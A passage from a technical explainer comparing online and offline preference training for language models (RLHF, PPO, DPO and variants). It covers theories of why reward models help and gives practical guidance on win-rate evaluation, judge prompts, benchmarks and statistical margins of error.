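| Every update (online) | 62.8 | 50.4 | 58.7 |

The offline run fell well behind the online run, although the same reward model ranked the answers to user prompts in every run. A reward model was therefore not enough to match online training. Repetition may explain part of the gap. There were only 1,000 user prompts, and one pass took 32 updates, so an offline run of 1,500 updates would go through the same answers about 47 times. The online run kept getting new answers to the same prompts.

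Another comparison also favours online training, but only in some settings. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO solved 58.0 per cent of the test problems and DPO solved 49.1 per cent. Plain fine-tuning on worked solutions reached 54.4 per cent, also ahead of DPO. At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO was slightly ahead of GRPO, with 34.0 per cent against 32.5. On the harder MATH problems, five methods at the 1.5-billion size scored within 0.54 percentage points of one another.

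Li ran no online training on the two larger models. The ranking of the offline methods reversed with model size. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy, was the worst at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. Otherwise, changing the loss made little difference. Li tested DPO and 19 variants with five seeds each, and no variant was significantly better than the original. The test needed no judge but required a particular answer format. One untrained model got 62.9 per cent of the answers right, but only 10.7 per cent in the required format, so some of the measured gains are probably in formatting.

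### When the optimiser falls short

If win rate is the goal, training directly on win rate should work best. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) tested this idea in *Preference learning made easy*. They count RLHF as direct training on win rate, because under the Bradley-Terry model the average reward is a rescaled form of win rate. DPO does not qualify, because a policy can lower its DPO loss by ranking the answers in its fixed training pairs better while moving probability to bad answers outside those pairs.

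Suppose half of a model's answers are strong and half are weak, and a strong answer beats a weak one 90 per cent of the time. Against a random answer from the same model, strong answers win 70 per cent of the time and weak ones 30 per cent. A model fine-tuned only on the winners of random pairs writes strong answers 70 per cent of the time, so its win rate over the original is 58 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A policy trained by RLHF with a very small β should write only strong answers and win 70 per cent of the time.

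Real runs did not reliably achieve this advantage. Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters on two dialogue datasets, using a separately trained preference model as both labeller and judge. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers came close to its predicted win rate, while RLHF fell well short. On the HH data, RLHF's win rate over the starting model ranged from 54.6 to 70.5 per cent across four values of β. Replacing the learned reward model with the judge itself lowered the range to 42.0–55.1 per cent, so errors in the reward model cannot explain the shortfall.

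The final training loss predicted the win rate much better than β or the source of the preference signal did. The researchers conclude that these methods underperform because they are hard to optimise, and suggest training with several random seeds. Huang and colleagues' two failed Pythia runs show how much the seed can matter. Zhang and Ranganath tried three learning rates for PPO and left most of its other settings at their defaults, so more tuning might have recovered some of the lost performance.

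### What confounds the comparisons

Tuning can reverse the result of a comparison. Xu and colleagues improved their PPO implementation step by step. They measured dialogue with a separate reward model and code by the share of introductory problems solved within five attempts.

| Training | Dialogue (reward) | Code (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.532 | 38.6 |
| PPO with batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0 |
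| + normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1 |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3 |
| + slowly updated reference policy | 0.718 | 44.4 |

Iterative DPO solved 34.2 per cent of the same code problems. That was 16 points more than the first PPO run and 10 points fewer than the last, so stopping after the first run would have reversed the ranking. In dialogue, the first PPO run already beat DPO, which scored 0.611. Uneven tuning is a less likely explanation for the result of Tang and colleagues, who tried many settings for offline training but only one for online training, although that one came from earlier tuning on the summarisation task.

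Differences of a point or two between single runs may be luck. Li found that a software bug gave the offline runs their data in the same order whatever the seed, so repeated runs produced identical results. With the bug fixed, the standard deviation of DPO's score was 0.6 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 2.0 at 3 billion. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO led DPO by an average of only 0.7 points, but this result is more convincing than its size suggests because PPO led on every dataset.

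The choice of data can matter more than the choice of method. When Ivison and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on different preference datasets, its average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, a spread more than ten times PPO's average lead over DPO. They gave both methods the same number of labels but not the same amount of compute, and PPO also had to generate and score its own answers. Tang and colleagues did not match compute either. These studies therefore don't show which method gives the better model for a fixed budget, since the money DPO saves could pay for more or better labels.

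The judge may also favor the same kinds of responses as the reward model, which would make online training look better than it is. The margin depends on the judge too. On AlpacaEval, Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO beat offline DPO by 30 points when an older version of GPT-4 was the judge, and by 23 points with GPT-4o. In their mathematics tests, which involve no judge, online DPO led by 5 points.

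### Choosing between them

DPO is a reasonable first choice for a team with little computing power or no experience of reinforcement learning, especially if the preference pairs come from the model it will train. If they come from another model, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on the preferred answers first, so that the reference policy is closer to the data. After DPO training, developers should choose among saved versions of the policy by win rate, because the DPO loss can improve while the answers get worse.

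Online training is worthwhile when a program can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, or when a reward model reliably scores the policy's own outputs. It also suits a team with many unlabeled prompts, which offline DPO cannot use. The team needs enough compute for several runs, because any run can fail. Ivison and colleagues, for example, trained a Llama 3 model with PPO that averaged 65.8 on their benchmarks, but after they added mathematics and coding prompts to the training mix, the same recipe gave 58.9, below the supervised model's 61.3.

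Semi-online DPO is a practical compromise for a team that already has a reward model, because it keeps most of the benefit of online training with a simpler loss.

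## Why a detour through a reward model can help

The advantage of two-stage training is hard to explain when both methods learn from the same preference pairs. A reward model fitted to those pairs contains no additional information about people's preferences, and the policy's new answers add no human judgments. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods should produce the same policy under ideal conditions. They examine five explanations for why two-stage training does better in practice and propose a sixth, that judging an answer is easier to learn than writing one.

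### No new information

The data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, makes the puzzle precise. If someone computes a reward model from a set of labels, then:

I(preferences; reward model) ≤ I(preferences; labels)

Here I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose a group of labelers care mainly about either accuracy or coverage, and the best possible guess at which one, based on their labels, is right 80 per cent of the time. A guess based on the reward model alone can't be right more often. Scoring a million new summaries does not raise that limit, because the scores depend only on the reward model and the summaries.

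The inequality limits how much information a reward model contains, but not how easily training can use that information. The number 8,633 contains all the information about its prime factors, 89 and 97, but finding them takes computation. Similarly, a reward model might put the information from the labels into a form that training can use more easily.

### When both routes lead to the same policy

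A policy can score an answer as a reward model does, with the sum of its log-probabilities for the answer's tokens as the score. The first theorem assumes that the two kinds of model can express exactly the same scoring functions. It leaves out the reference policy, and stage two maximises the average reward plus the policy's entropy. The argument has three steps:

1. Direct training finds the policy whose scores make the labels most probable. Suppose this policy gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their scores are then log 0.5, log 0.3 and log 0.2.
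2. Fitting a reward model minimises the same loss on the same labels over the same set of functions, so it finds the same scores.
3. With an entropy bonus, the best policy for any set of scores gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(score). This turns the scores back into 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which is the policy from step 1.

A second theorem adds the reference policy and shows that RLHF and DPO also produce the same policy. Both theorems assume exact optimisation at every stage, and the second also assumes that the network can represent the policy that minimises the DPO loss over all possible policies. Neither depends on the number of preference pairs or how well they cover the possible answers.

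Swamy and colleagues prove a related result for SPIN, a method that treats a human-written answer as preferred and a fresh answer from the policy as rejected. With a linear loss, SPIN's average update is the same as that of supervised fine-tuning, because the fresh answers contribute nothing on average. Suppose the policy gives two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Raising the first by 0.01 and lowering the second by 0.01 changes their log-probabilities by about +0.0143 and −0.0333. These changes cancel when weighted by how often the policy gives each answer. The result holds regardless of what the networks can express.

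### The gap in a controlled experiment

Swamy and colleagues tested where the theory departs from practice by training Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, using three random seeds. The reward model and the policy started from the same supervised model and learned from the same human labels. The online method was online DPO, in which the reward model ranked 25 summaries of each post. Offline DPO used the same loss and settings, so the two methods differed only in their training pairs. The researchers had tuned offline DPO carefully, and it scored well above earlier published results.

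GPT-4o judged the summaries of 600 posts, and online training led by 10 to 12 points. The lead stayed about the same as both methods learned from smaller fractions of the human labels. Both methods took the same number of steps, so extra training does not explain the lead. Online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, and it did better than a second pass of offline DPO.

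GPT-4o might have favoured some quirk of the online policies, so the researchers also computed the likelihood objective behind both methods, which doesn't require a judge. This objective combines fit to the preference data with KL divergence from the reference policy. A round of online training on top of offline DPO improved it too.

This experiment was "online" only in a weak sense. To save compute, the researchers sampled all the summaries once, from the starting policy, and did not refresh them during training. Lanchantin and colleagues called a very similar setup offline, and in their tests it did much worse than training with regular refreshes. The 10 to 12 points therefore measure the benefit of training on the model's own summaries, ranked by a reward model, instead of on the original human-labelled pairs.

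### Five explanations that fall short

Tang and colleagues concluded that answers from the current policy are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues object that the labels for those answers come from a reward model fitted to the old pairs. With unlimited computing power, someone could calculate the best policy for that reward model without sampling from the policy at all. This objection is theoretical, and fresh samples could still matter because real training runs have limited computing power.

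Offline methods may also fail to keep the policy close to the reference policy on answers outside their data, as in Xu and colleagues' example with answer C, but this does not seem to explain the whole gap. A KL penalty on the policy's own answers should correct this failure, yet adding one to DPO did not close the whole gap in earlier studies. SimPO does well on several benchmarks without any reference policy. The gap also remained in the TL;DR experiment, which used the same form of regularisation for both methods.

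Online training might also pose an easier optimisation problem. Redundant information can make a problem easier, just as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier even when the original clues already determine the solution. To test this, the researchers added posts from the supervised training set and had the reward model rank new summaries of them. This nearly tripled the number of training pairs but barely changed the win rate.

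Reward models might instead make better use of varied data, as they do for some tasks. A reward model for a maze can be learned from comparisons in which some routes that reach the exit are preferred to everything else, while a policy has to learn the right direction at every junction. The TL;DR pairs came from many different policies, so to test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset in which the supervised model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. A round of online training on top of offline DPO still raised the win rate.

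On this narrower dataset of the supervised model's own summaries, however, a first round of online training starting from the supervised model only matched offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the reward model was in effect relabelling the same summaries. The result also suggests that much of the original gap came from the source of the pairs.

The last of the five explanations is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers. The researchers used the same network to build an ordinary reward model, a scorer based on a policy's log-probabilities, and a scorer based on DPO's implicit reward. In best-of-n tests on new summaries, the ordinary reward model did best and DPO's implicit score did worst, as this explanation predicts. But the ranking was the same on held-out pairs from the original dataset, and this explanation does not account for a difference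 on familiar data.

### Checking is simpler than writing

For many problems, checking a solution is easier than finding one, a difference researchers call a generation-verification gap. You can quickly confirm that a route on a map visits every town once and returns to the start, but finding such a route can take a very long search. Similarly, a reward model for TL;DR has to recognise a good summary, while the policy has to generate one by choosing up to 53 tokens.

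Swamy and colleagues propose that the reward model learns a fairly simple rule from the labels, and that stage two then searches only among policies that are best for some simple rule. Direct training has to search among all policies. Suppose the task is to rank ten possible summaries. There are about 3.6 million possible rankings, so even with perfectly reliable labels, identifying the right one takes at least 22 comparisons. If the true ranking depends on just one of five measurable features, in either direction, only ten candidates remain and as few as four comparisons could be enough.

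Swamy and colleagues formalize this idea in a third theorem. If stage two finds the exact best policy, and the networks can represent the solutions involved, two-stage training gives the same result as direct training restricted to policies that are optimal for simple reward models. Offline training could therefore do equally well under that restriction, but they know of no way to impose it except by fitting a reward model first. In the abstract of the version published in 2026, they add that searching this smaller set of policies requires less data.

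The obvious objection is that DPO also fits a reward function, so it should benefit from a simple one too. But DPO has to express that function through the probability of each token, which can make it much more complicated. Consider two-word summaries with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives all four possibilities the same probability:

| First word | Rewards for the two possible endings | Best probability of this first word |
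|---|---|---|
| "Beach" | 2 and 0 | 0.61 |
| "Date" | 1 and 1 | 0.39 |

Both first words have an average reward of 1, but "Beach" is the better start because exp(2) + exp(0) is 8.39, while exp(1) + exp(1) is 5.44. The reward model only has to score finished summaries, but the policy's choice of first word depends on every way the summary could continue. With 53 tokens, the number of continuations is enormous.

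The hypothesis also depends on large networks learning simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones. Many studies of deep learning support this, though researchers disagree about the reason. As evidence from summarization, Swamy and colleagues report that in best-of-n tests, a reward model much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one gave no clear improvement. This suggests that judging TL;DR summaries takes less capacity than writing them, although it does not measure how complicated either task is.

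### Two tasks where the gap should close

If the hypothesis is right, online training should lose its advantage when checking is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues first tested this by making the writing easier. They asked for two-word summaries and cut the maximum length from 53 tokens to 5, so that the policy had few choices to make. GPT-4o wrote the summaries for the preference pairs, chose the better one in each pair, wrote the reference summaries and judged the results. Online training after offline DPO raised the win rate by about 1 point.

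The other test made checking harder by using ROUGE-L as the reward. ROUGE-L measures how many words of the reference summary appear in the new one in the same order. A perfect checker would have to store the reference summary for each post, and anything that stored them could get a top score by copying. Online training did not improve ROUGE-L. A second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy had not already reached the maximum.

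Both results fit the hypothesis, but they also have simpler explanations. A reward model for ROUGE-L has to predict the wording of reference summaries it has never seen. If it predicts badly, online training will fail for that reason alone. In the two-word test, 25 samples of at most five tokens may include few distinct summaries, which leaves the reward model little to distinguish. With 6,000 test posts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, so the 1-point gain could be noise, but a gap of 10 points would have been obvious.

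The labels in both tests also came from a model or a formula instead of people. All the experiments used variants of one summarising task and models of at most 6.9 billion parameters. They did not test two other predictions, that the gap should disappear with unlimited preference data and that it should grow on tasks that need long-range planning, such as extended conversations.

### Which model is too limited

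The equivalence theorems assume that the reward model and the policy can express the same functions. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when one of them cannot express the ideal solution. They assume unlimited data and exact optimisation, and measure each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
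|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the best policy** | Both methods reach it | DPO does at least as well |
| **Policy cannot** | Two stages do at least as well | Either can win, but they tie if both models can express the same functions |

Two-stage training finds the best available policy for the learned reward model, so errors in the reward model carry over to the policy. DPO avoids those errors, but it can go wrong if the policy is too limited to fit all the preferences. Shi and colleagues show that online DPO sometimes cannot match two-stage training in that case, even with new labels that follow the true preferences. They treat the generation-verification gap as an example of this, because the best policy can be more complicated than the reward it maximises.

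*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example in which DPO makes a policy worse, even with unlimited, correctly generated labels. The policy has only one parameter, θ, and gives answers A, B and C probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. It can therefore make A more likely only by making B less likely. Nearly all the preference pairs compare A with C. The table shows the calculation for β = 5.

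| Answer | True reward | Probability at the start | After DPO | After two-stage training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| B | 3 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| C | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Average reward | | 2.00 | 1.94 | 2.04 |

DPO matches the preference for A over C by raising θ to 0.2, which makes the best answer, B, less likely. A reward model can score each answer separately, so it learns from the few pairs involving B that B is best. Stage two then lowers θ. DPO's result here depends on the mix of training pairs, and it would have lowered θ too if most pairs had compared A with B.

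Shi and colleagues tested their predictions by training GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) to give safer answers. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. Two-stage training beat online DPO when only the policy was weakened. Online DPO did better when only the reward model was weakened, and also when both were, probably because the reward model was the weaker of the two. The models were small and another model supplied the true reward, but the experiment shows that which method does better can depend on which network has too little capacity.

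### When only a few features matter

Limited data can favour two-stage training even if both models are able to express the ideal solution. Shi and colleagues prove this for a task with two-token answers, in which the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. With n preference pairs, the error in the learned reward, measured as the average squared error in score differences, is roughly:

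reward model: k × log d / n

DPO: d / n

If k = 10 of d = 1,000 features matter, k × log d is about 69, so the reward model needs about a fourteenth as many pairs as DPO for the same error, ignoring constant factors. Training the reward model can take less data because it can search for a solution that uses few features. In DPO, the probability of the first token also has to reflect the value of every possible second token, which involves many more features and hides the simple pattern, as in the "Beach" and "Date" example.

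The size of this advantage depends on how the reward model is fitted. The formula applies to a method that considers every possible set of k features, and there are more than 10²³ ways to choose 10 from 1,000. For a computationally efficient method, the guaranteed error is larger, at √(k × log d / n). The proof that DPO cannot beat d / n also requires n to be at least about d², or a million pairs in this example. At that point the approximate errors are 0.00007 for the exhaustive method, 0.001 for DPO and 0.008 for the efficient method. The theorem therefore proves that the advantage exists in principle, but it doesn't show that ordinary reward model training achieves it.

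Some practical evidence points to the same effect. Shi and colleagues fitted reward models and DPO policies to between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, labelled either for general quality or for safety. As the number of comparisons fell, the reward models ranked answers better than DPO's implicit scores did. Shi and colleagues also cite work in which a reward model performed well using only 4.2 to 7.5 per cent of its features.

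### Rival accounts and newer evidence

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a policy can score answers accurately and still be very unlikely to write a correct one. This result is the strongest challenge to Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis. If DPO's implicit scores are weaker because DPO has to learn to write good answers, then a policy that scores answers accurately should also be able to write them. But a policy can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while its chance of writing a correct answer rises by a factor of no more than exp(δ/β). With δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, this factor is 148. If the reference policy writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the new policy could score every correct answer above every incorrect one and still write a correct answer only about once in 6.7 million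 attempts.

They confirmed this with the problem of finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with the DPO loss wrote no valid routes, even though it picked the valid route in 99.3 per cent of new pairs, compared with 98.0 per cent for an ordinary reward model.

Razin and colleagues instead attribute DPO's weaker scores to its reliance on exact wording. Raising the probability of one answer can lower the probability of a paraphrase of it. An ordinary reward model scores an answer using the network's internal representation of it, which is similar for answers with similar meanings. In one test, the preferred answers agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both ordinary reward models and DPO's implicit ones were always right on the original answers. On paraphrases, the ordinary models were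 still always right, but the implicit ones were right only about 2 per cent of the time. The difference was smaller on standard preference data, and the implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed, for example from general chat to mathematics or code.

This account provides a cause that the explanation based on better generalisation lacks. It may also explain the ROUGE-L result, because ROUGE-L rewards exact wording, so an ordinary reward model's tolerance for paraphrase does not help. However, Razin and colleagues measured how accurately models rank answers, not how well the trained policies write. Their proof weakens one argument for the generation-verification hypothesis but does not rule out that stage two benefits from searching fewer policies.

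Theory supports fresh samples more strongly when they come with fresh labels. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses online DPO in which each round's labels follow the true preferences. Each update brings the policy closer to the ideal one, so its next answers are more informative. To cut the error from 0.1 to 0.01, online DPO needs about twice as many samples in total, while an offline method can need 100 times as many. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because every round adds new information. The analysis does not explain the TL;DR result, where the reward model supplied all the new labels.

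Learning to check answers is not always easy, either. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge answers improved its accuracy by 10 per cent. The same training hardly improved a 1.7-billion-parameter model that judged its own answers, and using that model as the reward did not improve the policy. On this task the judge had to be more capable than the policy, but on TL;DR a much smaller reward model was enough.

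The benefit of online training may also shrink as models grow. *Aletheia* (2026) trained models to identify correct programs, using rewards based on known answers instead of a learned reward model. GRPO's lead over offline DPO fell from 23.27 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 6.65 at 14 billion. This fits Shi and colleagues' analysis, since a larger policy is less likely to be too limited, but the lead may also have shrunk because better models have less room to improve.

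## Running a win-rate evaluation

Most of the evidence for online training consists of win rates. The evaluator chooses the prompts, the policy's generation settings, the baseline and the judge's instructions, and each choice can change the win rate by several percentage points.

### From test prompts to a percentage

The prompts come from a test set not used in training. Developers who use win rate to choose among saved versions of a policy need a separate set of prompts for the final result. If ten versions were equally good and their measured win rates on 805 prompts differed only by independent chance errors, the highest measured rate would be about 2.7 points above the true rate on average.

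The policy then writes an answer to each prompt at a fixed sampling temperature. When Rafailov and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 0.25 on news articles, DPO's win rate fell by 5 points and PPO's by 3. A fair comparison uses the same temperature for every policy, or the best temperature for each, chosen on separate prompts. Other settings can cancel the temperature's effect. *RainbowPO* (2024) uses a temperature of 0.7 with a "top-p" of 0.1, which restricts each choice to the most likely tokens that together make up 10 per cent of the probability. Whenever the top token reaches 10 per cent alone, the policy has to pick it, so the output is close to that at temperature zero. A low temperature also makes results more repeatable, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against changing the temperature for that reason. If users will get answers sampled at 0.7, a test at zero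 doesn't measure the quality of those answers.

Each answer also needs a baseline answer to be compared with. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues used the answers labelers had preferred. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) used the same dialogue baseline to test a variant of DPO. Public benchmarks usually take their baseline answers from another language model.

The judge receives the prompt and both answers, and the order of the answers matters because judges often favour one position. Zheng and colleagues describe two remedies. The cautious one is to ask the judge twice, swapping the answers the second time, and to count a win only if the same answer wins both times and a tie otherwise. The less expensive one is to ask once, with the answers in random order.

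In an example with 100 prompts, the judge prefers the policy's answer in either order on 50, the baseline's in either order on 30, and whichever answer comes first on the other 20. The policy's win rate is 70 per cent if its answer always comes first and 50 per cent if it always comes second. Judging each pair in both orders and counting the 20 inconsistent results as ties gives 60 per cent. Random order also gives 60 per cent on average, but chance then decides those 20 verdicts, which adds a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Rafailov and colleagues used random order, which is also the default in AlpacaEval.

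Some judge prompts allow ties and others force a choice. Some evaluators drop ties instead of counting them as half a win. In the earlier dialogue comparison, PPO's win rate of 56 per cent over DPO would have been 58 per cent if ties had been dropped. Reporting the share of ties lets readers work out both figures.

The last step is to average the verdicts, counting a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Some evaluations also record how strong each preference is. The Arena-Hard prompt lets the judge call a win clear or slight. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) uses the probabilities the judge gives to the two possible verdicts, so a narrow preference might count as 0.6 instead of 1. An evaluator can also convert win rates into Bradley-Terry scores. With a single baseline, this does not change the ranking, because a model's score is log(w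 / (1 − w)), where w is its win rate.

### The judge prompt for TL;DR

Rafailov and colleagues wrote two prompts for judging summaries. In the simple one, the judge is given the post and two summaries, labelled A and B, and must choose the one that covers the most important points better. The concise one adds "without including unimportant or irrelevant details" and a statement that a good summary is precise and concise. With both prompts, the judge must first write a one-sentence comparison and then, on a new line, only the letter A or B, so it cannot declare a tie. A program can read the letter, and people can check the comparison.

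The researchers added the second, concise prompt because GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries under the simple prompt than people did. They tested both prompts by comparing summaries from three policies with PPO's summaries at a temperature of zero. DPO won 47 per cent of the time under the simple prompt and 54 per cent under the concise one, so the wording changed which method came out ahead. The supervised model's win rate rose from 27 to 32 per cent, while that of PPO at a temperature of 1 fell from 13 to 12. The human part of this check had at most 272 responses per comparison. If GPT-4 judged a similar number of pairs, neither of DPO's win rates is clearly different from 50 per cent.

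The main results use the concise prompt because its win rates were generally closer to those from human raters. For news articles, "news article" replaces "forum post" in the prompt. The dialogue evaluation uses a third prompt, with helpfulness as the only criterion. An evaluation report should include the full prompt and the exact version of the judge (here gpt-4-0314), because providers withdraw old versions.

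### Three public benchmarks

TL;DR tests one narrow skill. Developers of general assistants mostly use public prompt sets, three of which are common in research on preference training.

| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 80 questions, each with a follow-up | 805 instructions | 500, later 750 |
| Source | Written by the researchers, ten in each of eight categories | Five existing test sets | Requests from users of Chatbot Arena |
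| Content | Writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding and two kinds of general knowledge | Varied requests, such as finding information and coding | Hard software, mathematics and logic problems; the later version adds 250 creative writing requests |
| Judging | Two answers compared, or one answer graded | Comparison with GPT-4 Turbo's answers | Comparison with one fixed model's answers |

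MT-Bench tests whether a model can follow a conversation. In one of its questions, the model must first write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. For mathematics questions, the evaluator can give the judge a reference solution.

AlpacaEval was designed for quick, inexpensive testing. Its second version adjusts the win rate for answer length, a correction introduced in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes the program that selects the prompts using seven measures of quality, and reports a cost of about $20 per model evaluated.

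Scores on different benchmarks are not directly comparable because the prompts vary in difficulty and the baselines in strength. A policy that wins half its comparisons on AlpacaEval may win far fewer on Arena-Hard.

### Why win rate is the natural measure

A win rate, like a preference label, records only which of two answers was preferred. Asking the judge to grade each answer from 1 to 10 would remove the need for a baseline, but Zheng and colleagues warn that grades can miss small differences between two answers and are likely to change more than pairwise results when the judge changes.

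Zhang and Ranganath formalize this intuition as a theorem. They consider any evaluation method that takes a policy, a set of prompts, a baseline and a rater's preferences, and produces one number. They set two requirements for it.

The first requirement concerns preferences. If there is only one prompt, the policy always answers y, and the baseline always answers y₀, then the number must increase with the probability that the rater prefers y to y₀. In symbols, it must equal h(P(y beats y₀)) for some strictly increasing function h.

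The second concerns how often each answer occurs. If a policy behaves like policy 1 in 70 per cent of cases and like policy 2 in the other 30 per cent, its number must be 0.7 times policy 1's number plus 0.3 times policy 2's. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and mixtures of baseline answers.

Only one family of measures meets both requirements:

score = E[h(P(y beats y₀))]

Here E is the average over prompts, the policy's answers and the baseline's answers. The proof breaks the overall number down into cases with one prompt and one answer from each side. Any set of prompts is a mixture of single prompts, so the second requirement makes the overall number a weighted average of the numbers for each prompt. Applying the same requirement to the policy and then to the baseline splits each into single answers. The first requirement then fixes the number for each case.

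For example, on one prompt the policy might answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, while the baseline answers C 60 per cent and D 40 per cent.

| | Beats C | Beats D | Average against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

If h leaves the probabilities unchanged, the score is the ordinary win rate, 0.7 × 0.68 + 0.3 × 0.40, or about 0.60. An evaluator estimates this average by sampling one answer from each side for many such prompts and counting the wins.

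Other measures fail one of the requirements. ROUGE can rise when the rater's preference falls. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs does not measure how often the policy would write those answers, so a DPO policy can rank pairs well and still write badly.

The theorem allows h to be any increasing function, not only the one that gives the plain win rate, and the choice can change the ranking. A policy with a 60 per cent chance of winning on every prompt has a higher plain win rate than one with a 99 per cent chance on half the prompts and a 15 per cent chance on the rest, 60 per cent against 57. But if h is the log-odds, which recovers reward differences under the Bradley-Terry model, the second policy scores higher, 1.43 against 0.41. The second requirement is also a choice, since someone who cares mainly about a policy's worst answers would not accept a simple average.

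The theorem concerns the preferences of whichever rater the evaluator has chosen. Zhang and Ranganath define these preferences by the setting in which someone collects them, and in their own experiments the rater was a trained model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the theorem supports win rate as a summary of GPT-4's preferences, but it gives no reason to think that people would choose the same answers.

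### The margin of error

A win rate on a few hundred prompts is an estimate of the win rate on all the prompts of that kind. If every verdict is a win or a loss, the standard error, which measures the typical size of the chance error, is:

standard error = √(w × (1 − w) / n)

The standard error of a win rate w measured on n prompts is √(w(1 − w) / n). With w = 0.5 and n = 805, it is √(0.25 / 805), or 1.76 points. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so a measured win rate of 50 per cent on AlpacaEval has a margin of about 3.5 points. The margin is 3.6 points for 750 prompts, 4.4 for 500, and 11 for MT-Bench's 80 questions with one verdict per question. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts. Ties reduce the margin slightly. If a fifth of the AlpacaEval verdicts were ties and the rest split evenly, it would be 3.1 points.

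The formula assumes that the verdicts are independent. Sampling five answers to each of the 805 prompts gives 4,025 verdicts and an apparent margin of 1.5 points. But if the policy always wins on half the prompts and always loses on the other half, the extra answers add no information and the true margin is still 3.5 points. A clustered standard error corrects for this by treating all the verdicts on one prompt as a group. Verdicts on the two turns of an MT-Bench question, or on several versions of one request, also need to be grouped. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as simple ones.

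Extra answers help when the policy's randomness causes much of the variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2025 analysis by Wang that separates this noise from the noise due to the choice of questions. The paper also reports Messing's 2026 finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small. If that were true of a stated margin of 3.5 points, the real margin would be roughly 6 to 9 points.

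### Comparing two policies

Developers usually want to know whether one policy is better than another. Comparing the confidence intervals of their win rates is a poor way to tell, because both policies answer the same prompts and some prompts are hard for any policy to win. Subtracting one policy's verdict from the other's on each prompt removes the effect of this shared difficulty.

Imagine that policy X wins 54 per cent of its comparisons with the baseline on AlpacaEval and policy Y wins 50 per cent. If the two results came from different prompts, the margin on the gap of 4 points would be 4.9, so the gap could easily be chance. On the same prompts, the verdicts might agree 80 per cent of the time, with only X winning on 12 per cent of prompts and only Y winning on 8 per cent. The standard error of the gap is then:

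√((0.12 + 0.08 − 0.04²) / 805) = 1.57 points

The margin of error falls to 3.1 points, so chance alone is now unlikely to explain the gap. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends publishing these paired differences and their standard errors, which readers cannot calculate from two separate win rates. The evaluator can also have the judge compare X's and Y's answers directly.

Comparing many policies again raises the risk that one wins by luck. Six policies form 15 pairs. If all six were equally good and the 15 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false difference at the usual 5 per cent level would be 54 per cent. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired method to any number of models and corrects for the number of tests. It demonstrates the method with six open models on 1,497 multiple-choice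 questions in 14 subjects.

All these intervals treat the policy as fixed, so they show how the result might change with different prompts, but not with a different random seed in training. Variation between seeds does not matter for a claim about one finished model, but it can matter more than the choice of prompts when the claim is that one training method beats another, as Huang and colleagues' failed Pythia runs showed.

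Suppose win rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points. Sampling 805 prompts adds a standard error of 1.76 points, so a single run has a total standard error of √(3² + 1.76²), or 3.5 points, and a 95% margin of error of nearly 7 points. Using more prompts cannot bring the standard error below 3. Averaging five runs reduces the error from seeds to 3 / √5, or 1.3 points, but does not reduce the error from sampling prompts if all five runs use the same ones. Many published comparisons use a single run of each method and report only the error from sampling prompts.

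### Choosing the baseline

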